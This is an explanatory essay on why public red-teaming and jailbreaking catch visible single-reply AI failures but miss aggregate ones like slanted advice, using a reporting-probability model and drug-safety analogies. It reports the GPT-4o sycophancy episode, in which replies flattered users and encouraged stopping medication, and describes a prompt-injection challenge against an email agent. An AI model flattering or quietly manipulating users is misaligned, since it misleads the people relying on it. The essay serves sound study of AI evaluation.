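# Which AI failures the public looks for and which it overlooks

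## Who tests AI systems in public, and the kinds of failure they could find

In public testing of AI systems, people who do not work for the developer try to make a chatbot, an image generator or another AI product fail. An early case involved Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft designed to learn from its conversations and released on Twitter in 2016. Users talked to it in ways its developers had not foreseen, and in less than 24 hours it was posting racist and misogynistic messages, as Shen, DeVos and colleagues recount in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021). Microsoft then shut it down.

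Breaking chatbots has since become a pastime, and for some people a way to win prize money or make a political point. Much of what outsiders know about AI failures comes from these attempts. But people can only look for failures they would recognise, and news of a failure only spreads if others recognise it too. Some failures easily meet both conditions, while others, including some that could affect a great many users, meet neither.

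### Probing and ordinary use

A public searcher is a person outside the developer who tries, unpaid or for a prize, to make an AI system fail. Probing means using a system with that aim, and all other use is ordinary use. The prompts may be nearly the same. A cook who asks a chatbot which mushrooms go with veal is using it, while someone who asks whether poisonous death caps go with veal, hoping it will say yes, is probing it. The prober has decided beforehand what a failure would look like, but the cook has not and will notice only a failure that interferes with making dinner.

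People who stumble on a failure may then start probing for it. A researcher named Madland posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and the site's cropping software cut the preview down to Madland alone. After this accidental discovery, other users joined him in posting test images to see whose face the software would keep. They found a racial bias, although Twitter had said that it tested the software for bias before using it. Ordinary use can also turn up failures nobody had thought to test for. Shen and colleagues mention a product team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from an image-captioning system, and learned only after release that the system labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

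A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, link the word to harmful content such as instructions for building weapons, but an input that gets a model to write a rude limerick is also a jailbreak if the developer trained the model not to write one.

Red teaming is the attempt to find a system's failures by attacking it. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which OpenAI quotes in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Some people use the term more loosely, to include anyone who attacks a chatbot at home. Public red teaming falls between the two. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI in real-world use, uses this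 term for testing in which members of the public try a system under challenge conditions and may find failures that experts did not consider, for instance in another language or culture.

Organised red teams try to examine all the ways a system might do harm. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for public red teaming, says their main objective is coverage, a comprehensive view of this "harm surface". They work from lists of risks and sort their findings by type. Members of the public who search on their own have no such list, and nobody tracks which kinds of harm they haven't looked for.

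In a user-driven audit, ordinary users work together, usually on social media, to test a system they suspect of unfair behaviour, as the Twitter users did with the cropping software. Participants "might not have an explicit or even a consistent goal", according to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023).

A bounty is a payment that a developer or another organiser offers for reports of failures, and the bounty scope is the set of rules on which kinds of finding earn it. An incident database is a public collection of reported harms or near-harms involving AI, which its compilers draw mainly from news. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that the entries tend to be separate events that can involve any AI system. A reader can therefore count them by category but cannot use them to work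 out how a particular system generally behaves.

### What it takes to show a failure to a stranger

Some AI failures take more evidence than others to demonstrate to a stranger who has no reason to trust the person posting and will spend perhaps ten seconds on the post.

The easiest failures to show are those that take only one prompt and one reply. Most jailbreaks are of this kind. Older systems without a chat window had similar failures. For example, the programmer Alciné uploaded photographs to Google Photos and found that the app had labelled his Black friends "gorillas", which anyone could see from the picture and its label. Screenshots are easy to fake, but someone who doubts one can often check it by entering the same prompt.

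An aggregate failure is visible only across many conversations, over time or against a comparison group. Suppose a chatbot invents a court case in one legal answer out of fifty. Forty-nine people have no cause for complaint, and the fiftieth can show that it happens but not how often. Small business owners on Yelp suspected that the site's review filter was biased against businesses that did not buy advertising. This was even harder to show, because a single hidden good review could have many innocent explanations, and only a pattern across many businesses could support the charge. Researchers who audit algorithms plan from the start to look for patterns across many outputs. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) adopts a definition from Metaxa and colleagues, who describe an audit as a method of "repeatedly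 querying an algorithm and observing its output".

People usually need a comparison group to detect unfair treatment. The entrepreneur Hansson noticed that the credit limit on his Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although she had the higher credit score and the couple filed joint tax returns. He could make the comparison because they were married. Most people who apply for a loan, or ask a chatbot what salary to request, see only their own answer. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) write in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* that people may not know whether their treatment was wrong until they can compare it with the experience of others. They add that the commonly accepted notions of fairness apply to groups, whereas Hansson's comparison covered only one couple. The law has long had the same problem with human decision-makers. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair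 Admissions* (2025) notes that discrimination against an individual may be hard to detect even where a disparity between groups is plain.

Gradual drift, a slow change in a system's behaviour or in its effect on a user, is also hard to notice because no single step is striking. For example, a man asks a chatbot to check his emails before he sends them. By spring he has it draft them, and by the following winter he does not trust himself to write to his landlord unaided. Every conversation was helpful, and none would concern anyone if he posted it. When the system itself changes, people need a record of its old answers to detect the drift.

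Some errors appear in full in a single reply, but only a person who knows the right answer can see them. An unverifiable error is a wrong answer that the person who receives it has no practical way to check. Suppose a daughter uses a chatbot to translate a letter from her father's hospital into a language she cannot read, and sends the result to her aunt. If the translation gets the dose wrong, the daughter cannot tell by looking at it. Someone else may be able to check the same answer. Google Translate at one time translated the Persian for "condolences" as "congratulations" when the sentence concerned people from certain countries, Lebanon among them. The computer engineer who caught this could compare the two versions, so for him it was a single-exchange failure, and other users quickly tested it with their own examples. A reader who had only the English would have seen a fluent sentence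 and had no reason to doubt it.

Quiet manipulation is influence on a user's beliefs or choices that the user does not notice. For example, someone asks a chatbot to lay out the case for a fixed-rate and a variable-rate mortgage. The chatbot presents the fixed rate first and describes it more warmly, and she chooses it and regards the choice as her own. Bengio and colleagues define manipulation as changing people's beliefs or behaviour to achieve some goal without their full awareness. The sense used here is broader because it includes influence that nobody intended, which may be an accident of training. In either case, the user is best placed to report the influence but has not noticed it.

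Some faults can be either single-exchange or aggregate failures, depending on their strength. One example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users were soon posting replies in which it validated conspiracy theories or encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Those replies were absurd enough that a single one showed the fault. But if a model is only slightly too agreeable about a business plan, its replies look like ordinary politeness. To show the fault, someone would have to give the model the same plan many times, sometimes as the user's own and sometimes as a rival's, and compare the verdicts.

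### A forbidden recipe and a tilted recommendation

Suppose users can talk one chatbot into giving a recipe for an explosive, which its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose also that another chatbot gives shopping advice, and in one answer out of a hundred it slightly favours a brand that is a little worse or a little more expensive than the best choice for that customer.

The person who gets the recipe knew beforehand what would count as success, so they recognize it when it arrives, complete with quantities. But someone who gets the tilted advice sees three sensible reasons to buy a vacuum cleaner, and the vacuum cleaner works. Nothing in the reply distinguishes it from the ninety-nine unbiased ones, and the customer is thinking about carpets rather than the chatbot.

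Someone who gets a chatbot to produce a bomb recipe can publish the prompt so that others can repeat the result. This proves that the system can produce something its developer tried to prevent, but not that the recipe works or adds anything to what a library holds. Few readers could judge whether it works, and testing it would be dangerous. People can also disagree about whom the system failed. In a LessWrong discussion titled *stop posting prompt injections on twitter and calling it "misalignment"*, one commenter observed that the user who asks for a bomb recipe may well want it, so the model is at odds with the company that trained it, not with the user. Still, anyone can see that there was a rule and that the output breaks it.

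The customer with the vacuum cleaner cannot prove from one reply that the shopping assistant favors a brand, since it has to recommend something. A serious case would require many hundreds of answers to comparable questions, and a standard, fixed in advance, for the best recommendation. It would also have to show that the assistant favored the brand by more than the normal variation in a chatbot's answers. The company could reply that the brand is popular, or that the reviewers behind the standard were wrong about suction. If the assistant favored the brand only when customers seemed well off, a tester who did not vary that detail would miss it.

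Finally, the user has to decide to post the failure. The recipe is alarming or funny, and a single image shows all of it. The customer has nothing to post because they noticed nothing. A suspicious customer could write that the chatbot seems to favor one brand, and a patient one could publish a spreadsheet, but neither post is likely to spread widely. Dai, Raji and colleagues write that social media surface the problems that are "amenable to virality", while other flaws may affect only a small share of users "in ways that cannot be constructed as a popular tweet".

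This comparison doesn't show which failure matters more. The recipe does harm only if someone makes the explosive, but that harm could be grave. The tilt costs each customer a few pounds, but if the chatbot answers a million shopping questions a day, it gives ten thousand bad answers a day. That could continue for years, even if the recipe prompt made headlines and the developer fixed that failure within a week.

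### What failed attacks are evidence of

People often argue that a system must be sound if the public has attacked it for years without serious result. This reasoning works in cryptography, where confidence in a cipher grows with the number of capable people who have tried and failed to break it. It works there because the attackers all target the property that users rely on, the secrecy of the message, and because a successful attack is obvious to everyone who sees it.

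Public attacks on AI systems sometimes come close to that model. Early in 2026 the programmer Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent an email address and invited strangers to trick it into revealing the contents of a file of secrets. In such an attack, called a prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material the system reads, hoping the system will follow them. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about the subject, some 2,000 people made about 6,000 attempts, and none got the secret. He concluded that developers' efforts to train their models against such attacks appear to work, but warned that the result "provides no guarantees" against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

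In his account of the challenge, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026), Irarrázaval wrote that most of the attacks he had seen were single emails, and he thought a patient attacker who built up a correspondence would be more dangerous. The challenge was also limited by its design, because everyone was after the same secret. No one had a reason to check whether the agent summarised honest mail correctly or treated some senders worse than others. Thousands of failed attempts to extract a password are reasonable evidence that an agent can protect one against attacks of that sort, but they have no bearing on whether its summaries are fair. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that even when testers look for the right failure, finding none is weak evidence about very rare harms.

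Years of public attacks on chatbots amount to many such challenges, mostly with no organiser and with targets the searchers chose themselves. When the public reports no failure of some type, the failure may be absent, nobody may have looked for it, the people who met it may have been unable to recognise it, or someone may have recognised it but had no way to convince a stranger. How much anyone can infer from the public's silence depends on how well the evidence can separate these explanations for each type of failure.

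## How a failure becomes publicly known

An AI failure becomes publicly known when someone has a conversation in which it can occur, the system fails, and the user recognises the failure and posts it. If any of these steps almost never happens, the public will hear almost nothing about the failure, even if it is common.

### Multiplying the steps

A simple product describes the chain. The expected number of public reports is

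R = N × q × p × v × s

N is the number of conversations people have with the system over some period, and q is the share of them in which the failure can occur, such as those where the user requests a forbidden recipe or advice on what to buy. p is the chance that the system fails in such a conversation, v is the chance that the user recognises the failure, and s is the chance that a user who has recognised it posts it. The product of these five terms covers the part of the process that depends on users. A post may still need a journalist's interest before it enters an incident database.

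*Quantification of the sensitivity of early detection surveillance* (Cameron, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) uses nearly the same calculation to estimate how reliably cattle farmers in North Africa would bring foot-and-mouth disease to official notice. Vets from Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia put the chance that an infected animal shows visible signs at 95%, the chance that the farmer sees them at 95%, and the chance that the farmer then calls a vet at 70%. They considered the later steps, in which the vet takes a sample and a laboratory finds the virus, almost certain. Multiplying the chances for all the steps gives 62.5%. The figures were the vets' general impressions, not measurements, but on their account the main weakness was farmers who saw a sick cow and called nobody, which corresponds to a low s.

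If each conversation with a flawed system independently has the same small chance of leading to a public report, the chance of no reports is very close to e^(−R), where R is the expected number of reports and e is about 2.718. That chance is 37% when R is 1, 5% when R is 3, and about one in 8,000 when R is 9.

### What silence does to a prior belief

Animal health authorities often have to decide whether a region is free from an infection that no test has found there. In *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) describe this task as quantifying "the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence". The same reasoning applies to deciding whether a chatbot is free from failures when nobody has complained about it.

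Let π be the probability someone gives to the flaw before looking at any reports, and assume for now that nobody posts false ones. If the flaw does not exist, silence is certain. If it does exist, silence has probability e^(−R). Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that the flaw exists, given silence:

P(flaw | silence) = π × e^(−R) / (π × e^(−R) + 1 − π)

Silence multiplies the odds that the flaw exists by e^(−R). When R is close to zero, this factor is close to one, so silence barely changes the odds. As R grows, the factor shrinks toward zero and silence becomes strong evidence that the flaw does not exist.

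All the numbers in this example are invented. One chatbot may have a flaw that lets users obtain forbidden content, and another may have a flaw that slants its advice. In both cases N is 10 million, p is 0.01, s is 0.1 and π is 0.5. Only q and v differ, q because far more people ask for advice than for forbidden content, and v because forbidden content is far easier to recognise.

| | Forbidden content | Slanted advice |
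|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations that touch the trigger (q) | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Conversations that touch the trigger | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failures, if the flaw exists | 100 | 10,000 |
| Chance that the user recognises a failure (v) | 0.9 | 0.0001 |
| Failures that users recognise | 90 | 1 |
| Expected public reports (R) | 9 | 0.1 |
| Chance of silence, if the flaw exists | 0.0001 | 0.905 |
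| Probability of the flaw after silence | 0.0001 | 0.475 |

There is one public report for roughly every 11 failures that produce forbidden content, but only one for every 100,000 pieces of slanted advice. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that forbidden content can be obtained. If they hear of no cases, they can practically rule it out. If they start with the same probability for slanted advice, hearing of no cases lowers it only to about 47.5%, even though slanted advice would have occurred 100 times as often as forbidden content.

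When the possible flaw is slanted advice, a lack of complaints barely changes people's beliefs about whether it exists. Someone who gave the flaw a probability of 0.9 will lower it only to 0.89, and someone who began at 0.1 will end at 0.09.

### Changing the numbers

The result for slanted advice depends heavily on v. If one user in a thousand recognised the slant, rather than one in ten thousand, R would be 1 and silence would reduce the probability of the flaw to about 0.27. If one in a hundred did, R would be 10 and the probability would fall to about 0.00005. Researchers have measured recognition of some failures in experiments, but for many others we can only guess v, and that guess can determine the conclusion.

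The formula multiplies N by v, so a tenfold increase in either has the same effect. With 100 million conversations, silence about slanted advice would again leave a probability of 0.27. Silence would become as informative as it is about forbidden content after 900 million conversations, and by then a chatbot with the flaw would have given slanted advice 900,000 times.

The absence of known jailbreaks is weak evidence that a little-used chatbot has none, even though its users would recognise one at once. Suppose a hospital's appointment chatbot has had 100,000 conversations and the other values are the same as in the forbidden-content case. R is then only 0.09, and the absence of public reports leaves the probability of the flaw at about 0.48.

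The meaning of "no flaw" depends on p. In the forbidden-content case, silence is evidence against a flaw that appears in one out of a hundred relevant conversations. If the flaw appeared in one out of ten thousand, R would drop from 9 to 0.09 and silence would be very weak evidence. Vets deal with this by choosing a "design prevalence", the lowest level of infection that they want their surveillance to detect. As Meletis and colleagues explain, declaring a population free from infection then means that any infection is rarer than that level.

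A single value of p is also a simplification, because some queries are more likely than others to produce a given failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) gave each query its own probability of producing a particular unwanted behaviour. The highest probability they observed rose predictably as they looked at more queries. A model can therefore behave safely in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information after billions of requests, because some of those requests will be much better at drawing it out than any in the trial. The researchers could forecast such behaviour for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. However, developers must name the behaviour in advance, so the method helps estimate p only for failures somebody has already thought of, and it doesn't show whether users would notice them.

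### When searchers copy one another

The calculation treats each conversation as a separate chance to find the flaw. But much public probing consists of people trying a jailbreak they saw online, perhaps with a word or two changed, so ten thousand attempts may test far fewer distinct ideas.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the 10,000 conversations about forbidden content contain only 100 different prompts, each tried by 100 people. Suppose also that a prompt works either every time or never, and that if the flaw exists, each prompt has a one in a hundred chance of working. R is still 9, because on average one prompt works and the 100 people who try it produce nine posts. But even if the flaw exists, there is now a 37% chance that no prompt works and nobody has anything to post. If nobody posts, the probability of the flaw is therefore about 0.27, compared with 0.0001 in the original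 calculation.

It is uncertain how much people who probe chatbots copy one another, but research on ordinary software offers some evidence of how a crowd of searchers behaves. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a website through which companies pay outsiders to report security bugs. Most programmes had a burst of discoveries within weeks of launch, followed by a long decline. Each researcher found only a limited number of bugs in any one programme, but programmes with twice as many researchers yielded slightly more than twice as many bugs.

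Maillart and colleagues argue that each researcher has a particular combination of skills and habits of mind, which leads them to some bugs and not others. Once a researcher has found those bugs, further effort turns up less and less, and someone with a different background is more useful. If this also holds for chatbots, the variety of people testing them matters more than the number of attempts, so a few dozen nurses or tax advisers may add more than a thousand security enthusiasts.

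The same study showed that new programmes drew researchers away from existing ones. Something similar could happen when a developer releases a new model. An older model might then get few reports only because the people who used to attack it have moved on, even though many ordinary users still rely on it.

The assumption that there are no false reports is also weaker for chatbots than for cattle. Meletis and colleagues say that vets can usually assume this because they investigate every positive test until they confirm it or rule it out. Nobody does this for every post about a chatbot. If people post false reports at the same rate whether or not the flaw exists, those reports don't change how strongly silence suggests that the flaw is absent. But silence will then be rare, and a report will no longer prove that the flaw exists.

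### Whether enough users will find everything

One objection is that popular chatbots have so many users that even a very small chance of each one recognizing a failure is enough to expose it. The programmer Eric Raymond made a similar, well-known claim about open-source software in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997): "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." In his longer version, almost every problem will become clear quickly if there are enough testers and co-developers, and the fix will be "obvious to someone" (reproduced in a set of university course notes also titled *The Cathedral and The Bazaar*).

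This argument has considerable merit. Because v is an average over all users, a few who nearly always notice a problem can offset many who never do, and a large chatbot's users include pharmacists, statisticians and people who ask the same question twice. In the slanted-advice case, a billion conversations would raise R to 10, and silence would then be excellent evidence.

When a failure is visible, a crowd can also be much better at catching it than a small team of professionals. Cameron and colleagues compared farmers' reports of foot-and-mouth disease with a hypothetical weekly survey for bird flu, in which inspectors tested 30 birds in each of 100 barns, out of 233,770. They put the chance of catching a first outbreak in time at 61% for the farmers and 0.029% for the survey. The survey's chance was so low, despite some 12,000 laboratory samples a month, because the inspectors would almost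 certainly be in the wrong barns. The examples involve different diseases and use illustrative figures, but the farmers have an advantage because somebody is looking at nearly every cow. That advantage also grows as the disease spreads. If each affected farm has a 62.5% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that at least one of three does so is about 95%.

But Raymond's claim requires the problem to be obvious to someone, and an aggregate failure may not be obvious to anyone. Suppose a fair shopping assistant would put a certain brand first in 20% of its answers, and a slanted one does so in 23%. Even an expert on vacuum cleaners could not tell from one answer which assistant had written it. For a customer who sees only one answer, v is zero, and multiplying it by any N still gives zero.

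A tester who already knew the fair share was 20% would need about 700 answers before the gap of three percentage points reached two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. Customers of a popular assistant receive that many answers in a very short time, but each sees only their own. One person who collects 700 answers can therefore find a gap that a million customers have missed, unless somebody pools the customers' answers.

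Farmers face the same limit. Cameron and colleagues write that watching for signs of disease is "of no value" when infected animals have no symptoms, and that detection then normally requires laboratory tests. They add that nobody will spot one sick shrimp in a pond, but deaths may become noticeable once about 20% of the shrimp are diseased. GPT-4o's flattery likewise became noticeable once individual replies were absurd.

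### Birth defects and heart attacks

Drug safety offers a useful comparison because doctors and patients have long reported suspected side effects voluntarily, and researchers have sometimes found out later what those reports missed.

The German company Chemie Grünenthal released thalidomide as a sedative in the late 1950s, and doctors soon also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that more than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations. The best known was phocomelia, in which the long bones of a limb are short or missing. It had been rare until then. *Safety surveillance for PrEP in pregnant and breastfeeding women*, a paper on HIV-prevention drugs, lists phocomelia from thalidomide among the well-known dangers in pregnancy that doctors identified from individual case reports.

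Nobody could overlook a child born without arms, but it still took several years to identify thalidomide as the cause. *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*, a biographical article, recounts that people considered a genetic condition, pollution and nuclear radiation. In 1961 two doctors working independently, Lenz in Germany and McBride in Australia, linked the defects to the drug. Recognizing the failure therefore required both noticing the harm and tracing it to its source. A user who gets a forbidden recipe from a chatbot does both at once because the harm is on the screen, but a man who slowly loses confidence in his own writing may notice the loss and never connect it with the chatbot.

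Rofecoxib, a painkiller used mainly for arthritis, came onto the market in 1999. It increased the risk of heart attacks, but many of the people who took it were old enough to have them anyway. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026), a study of British patients, those who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure were 74 years old on average. A family doctor whose 74-year-old patient had a heart attack would hardly have suspected the arthritis tablets, because nothing about the individual case showed whether the drug had caused it.

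Controlled trials eventually revealed that the painkiller rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attacks. In a trial whose results reached the US drug regulator in 2000, 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, against 0.1% of those on another painkiller, naproxen. The first people to interpret the trial thought the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. In September 2004 a trial called APPROVe, which compared rofecoxib with a placebo, found more heart attacks and strokes among patients on rofecoxib after 18 months of treatment, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug that month. Recognizing the danger required a comparison group whose own risk people understood. Testing a chatbot for slant by comparing it with a rival raises the same problem, because any difference could come from slant in the rival.

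By then more than 80 million people had taken rofecoxib, so a lack of users does not explain why its harm was discovered slowly. The APPROVe trial had found 16 additional heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients, which Moslemzadeh and colleagues say could amount to 1.3 million worldwide. This estimate is rough because it applies the trial's rate to everyone who ever took the drug.

Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, later examined when different kinds of data could first have revealed the problem with rofecoxib. In the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects, reports of heart attacks passed the usual statistical threshold only in the last quarter of 2004, after the withdrawal. In European health records, which doctors and hospitals kept whether or not they suspected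 the drug, a signal appeared as early as the third quarter of 2000. The researchers warn that their method did not correct for other differences between patients who took the drug and those who did not, so part of that early signal may have been bias. Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British records and adjusted for many such differences. They could detect the risk two or three years after the drug's launch, depending on whether they compared patients with themselves at earlier times or with other patients.

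Case reports are still useful in general. Stricker (2018), in *Adverse reaction signal detection methodology in pharmacoepidemiology*, considers the medical literature and the national reporting systems that governments set up after thalidomide the most effective way of recognising new side effects. They work well when a harm is so unusual that a single case makes a doctor wonder about the cause. Detecting a small increase in a common problem requires records of people who did not suspect a side effect.

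### Reports after publicity

Publicity changes both v and s, because people learn what to look for and have a reason to come forward. Drug researchers call the resulting increase in reports of a known side effect notoriety bias. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events associated with selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor antidepressants in children and adolescents* (2026) uses the term and notes, among the limits of its data, that people may report striking events more readily than inconspicuous ones.

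Rofecoxib is an extreme example. The World Health Organization's database eventually held 2,422 reports of heart attacks in which the drug was the suspected cause. Patadia and colleagues found that 93% of these heart attacks had happened before the drug was withdrawn, but that the reports came in afterwards. Doctors may have felt more confident about reporting once a regulator had acted, and the researchers also wonder whether lawyers encouraged patients to come forward.

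In New Zealand, many patients who took the antidepressant venlafaxine had to switch to a generic version. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding Following a Generic Medication Switch* documents that the national monitoring centre received an average of six reports of adverse reactions a month before the media took an interest, and about 79 a month during four months of television coverage. The coverage may have made some of the additional patients really feel worse, since people can develop symptoms because they expect them, which is called a nocebo response.

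Reports about AI systems could easily follow the same course. Once Madland had posted his cropped photograph, other Twitter users knew what to test for. Fifty posts about one kind of failure may therefore come from one person who discovered it and forty-nine who had read about it. The later posts can still be useful, for example if they show that the failure occurs with different inputs, but the number of posts does not measure how often the failure happens to people who are not looking for it.

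Report counts can even rank the risks of two products in the wrong order. In 2012, soon after the blood thinner dabigatran came onto the market, reports of bleeding among its users greatly outnumbered those for warfarin, a much older drug. Researchers then followed more than 140,000 patients and found that bleeding was about twice as common with warfarin. According to *Have Current Systems of Pharmacovigilance Had Their Day?*, dabigatran probably drew more reports because it was new.

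## What people who probe say they want

People's reasons for probing AI systems affect which failures they look for. Someone who wants a funny screenshot will try different prompts from someone who worries about medical advice. Researchers have asked probers about their reasons in long interviews and a large survey. They have also asked people who build collections of test prompts how they pick their targets.

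### Curiosity, fun and an audience

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) draws on interviews, held in December 2022 and January 2023, with 28 people who were attacking the newly released ChatGPT and similar models. The interviewers started with those who were most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, and asked each one to suggest others. This is a good way to map a small scene, but we can't learn much from it about everyone who has tried to trick a chatbot. One participant thought the active circle on Twitter had at most a dozen people, who kept passing the same ideas around.

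The participants included a distinguished engineer, a game designer, several academics and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Nearly all were men. The researchers approached 12 people who were not men, but only four agreed to talk. The researchers suggest that their method also found few women to approach because women report less interest in tinkering with technology.

More than half of the 28 participants attacked models in their own time because they enjoyed it (the researchers avoided exact counts). One described wondering whether a model would do a particular thing, then losing an hour or two to trial and error. Many also worried about harm, including one who wanted the public to see that the head of OpenAI did not have the technology under control. Some already worked on professional red teams, and another hoped someone would hire him to attack models. Other people probe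 for prize money or for political reasons, such as unmasking suspected bots in an online argument. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) defends this unmasking as a form of peacebuilding.

Many participants also mentioned the credit they got from other people online. One had asked ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*, and estimated that 100,000 people saw the post. The model did what the user asked and the result was funny, so anyone who probes for attention can get just as much of it without finding a failure.

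Some participants described games in which the player has to "get the model to" do something. The topics included making methamphetamine, ideas for crimes, tax evasion, cannibalism, raising the dead and turning the world into paper clips. One participant set such challenges for friends and family. None of the games involved getting the model to give slightly bad advice, which would leave a player unable to tell whether they had won.

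The participants named less visible failures, such as bias and untruthful answers, among the risks they hoped to expose, and a few worried about people relying on information the model had made up. One described a grid of attributes such as race, age and body type against methods of attack, which a tester could fill in to see where a model failed more often. This could reveal an aggregate failure, though few hobbyists seem to have worked this way. Inie and colleagues found that professionals looked for ways in which a model could fail, while hobbyists often just wanted it to obey them.

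One participant defined red teaming as getting a model to do something that you want and its creators do not. This definition describes jailbreaks well, but it leaves out failures nobody wants, such as a wrong dose in a translated hospital letter.

### Fifteen minutes to an afternoon

Apart from the professionals, most participants estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, and occasionally a day if they meant to write about it. That is often long enough for a jailbreak, because one success shows that it can be done. Inie and colleagues note that attackers have no clear stopping rule and finish when the output is good enough. They therefore learn that a failure is possible, but seldom how often it happens.

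Many other failures take longer than an afternoon to find. The chatbot that invents a court case in one legal answer out of fifty has about a one in three chance of doing so for someone who asks it 20 legal questions, and that person will notice only if they look up every case it cites. Catching the slanted shopping assistant would take about 700 answers, or nearly six hours of typing and note-taking at 30 seconds each.

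Most participants were also not equipped to detect gradual drift, because they kept no organised record of their prompts or the models' replies, though many thought they should. People who probe every week spend many hours on it over a year, but Inie and colleagues report that either the goal or the model is new each time, so the hours don't add up to one long test.

Repeating a prompt many times doesn't solve the problem by itself. One participant described people who find a prompt that draws a toxic reply, run it 100 times, get 12 toxic replies and announce that the model is 12% toxic. Their figure applies only to that prompt, which they chose because it had already worked.

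All of this depends on what people said about themselves. The researchers asked participants to share their screens and attack a model during the call, which let them check the methods people described but not their motives. Participants said they meant no harm, and the researchers concede that anyone who had used a model for something illegal was unlikely to tell them. Interviews are also a poor way to learn which failures probers miss, since nobody can report a failure they didn't recognise. They are more useful for learning what a prober counts as success, because people can usually describe what they were trying to get.

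### One regular user in four

The 28 interviews can't show how common probing is among ordinary users, but *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) provides better evidence. In June and July 2024, the researchers screened 3,270 UK adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. About 36% used a chatbot at least once a week, and the researchers analysed full answers from 906 of these regular users. About a quarter of the 906 (231 people) said they had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had at first refused. If they were typical of regular users, roughly 9% of UK adults had done this by mid-2024.

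In the survey, 351 people said a chatbot had refused a request of theirs. Of these, 231, or about two-thirds, tried to get past a refusal, so this was the usual response among these users. Grosse and Ebert wonder whether "jailbreaking" is the right word for what is mostly people exploring a new technology.

The researchers also asked people for their motives, allowing more than one answer. Exploring the chatbot's abilities or limits drew 129 answers, entertainment 121, and wanting the information 120. The even split depends partly on the questionnaire, which offered only these three reasons and "other". The researchers had started with two reasons and added testing limits after people who tried an early version of the questionnaire suggested it. There was no option for attention, professional interest or concern about harm, all of which came up in the interviews.

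Some of the 231 people were hardly probing. One was writing a book with a chatbot's help and wanted a gory scene that the chatbot refused to describe. Another knew that a chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Both wanted an answer and had no interest in making the system fail, but the survey groups them with people who were testing a chatbot's limits for fun.

The survey also misses a great deal of probing because it counts only attempts that follow a refusal. Someone who copies a role-play prompt from Reddit and succeeds on the first try has never met a refusal, and could truthfully answer no. So could someone who asks a chatbot a medical question twice to see whether the answers agree, or who changes the name on a CV to check for slanted advice, since neither test depends on a refusal. The quarter is an estimate of how many regular users have pushed against a refusal. It doesn't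 measure how many have looked for anything else, or how many of the attempts succeeded.

Among regular users, about 32% of men had tried to get past a refusal, compared with 16% of women. This is better evidence of a male skew than the interviews, because it doesn't depend on who was prominent online or who agreed to a long call. But men may be more willing to admit to trying, or more likely to remember it. If the gap is real, it matters because different people may find different AI failures, as Maillart and colleagues found with bugs in software security.

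*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), a study in which people probed models for bias against groups they belonged to, describes what such differences can add. One participant drew on experience as a private tutor from a *jibangdae*, a Korean university outside the Seoul area. Colleagues had explained that parents in one district usually wanted tutors from prestigious universities. The participant made up a scene in which a parent politely interviews a *jibangdae* graduate, then disparages the tutor on the phone to a friend.

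Few outsiders would have thought of that scene. But the prompt asks for a prejudiced character, so a nasty reply shows only that the model will write prejudice on request. To find out whether the model would rank a *jibangdae* graduate's application lower, a tester would have to submit many pairs of applications that differed only in the university.

### Where researchers get their targets

Academic researchers have more time than hobbyists and software that can send thousands of prompts, so they could look for failures that take longer than an afternoon to find. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who had built or reused public collections of prompts for attacking language models. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. Nineteen of the 22 tested only one prompt and one reply at a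 time.

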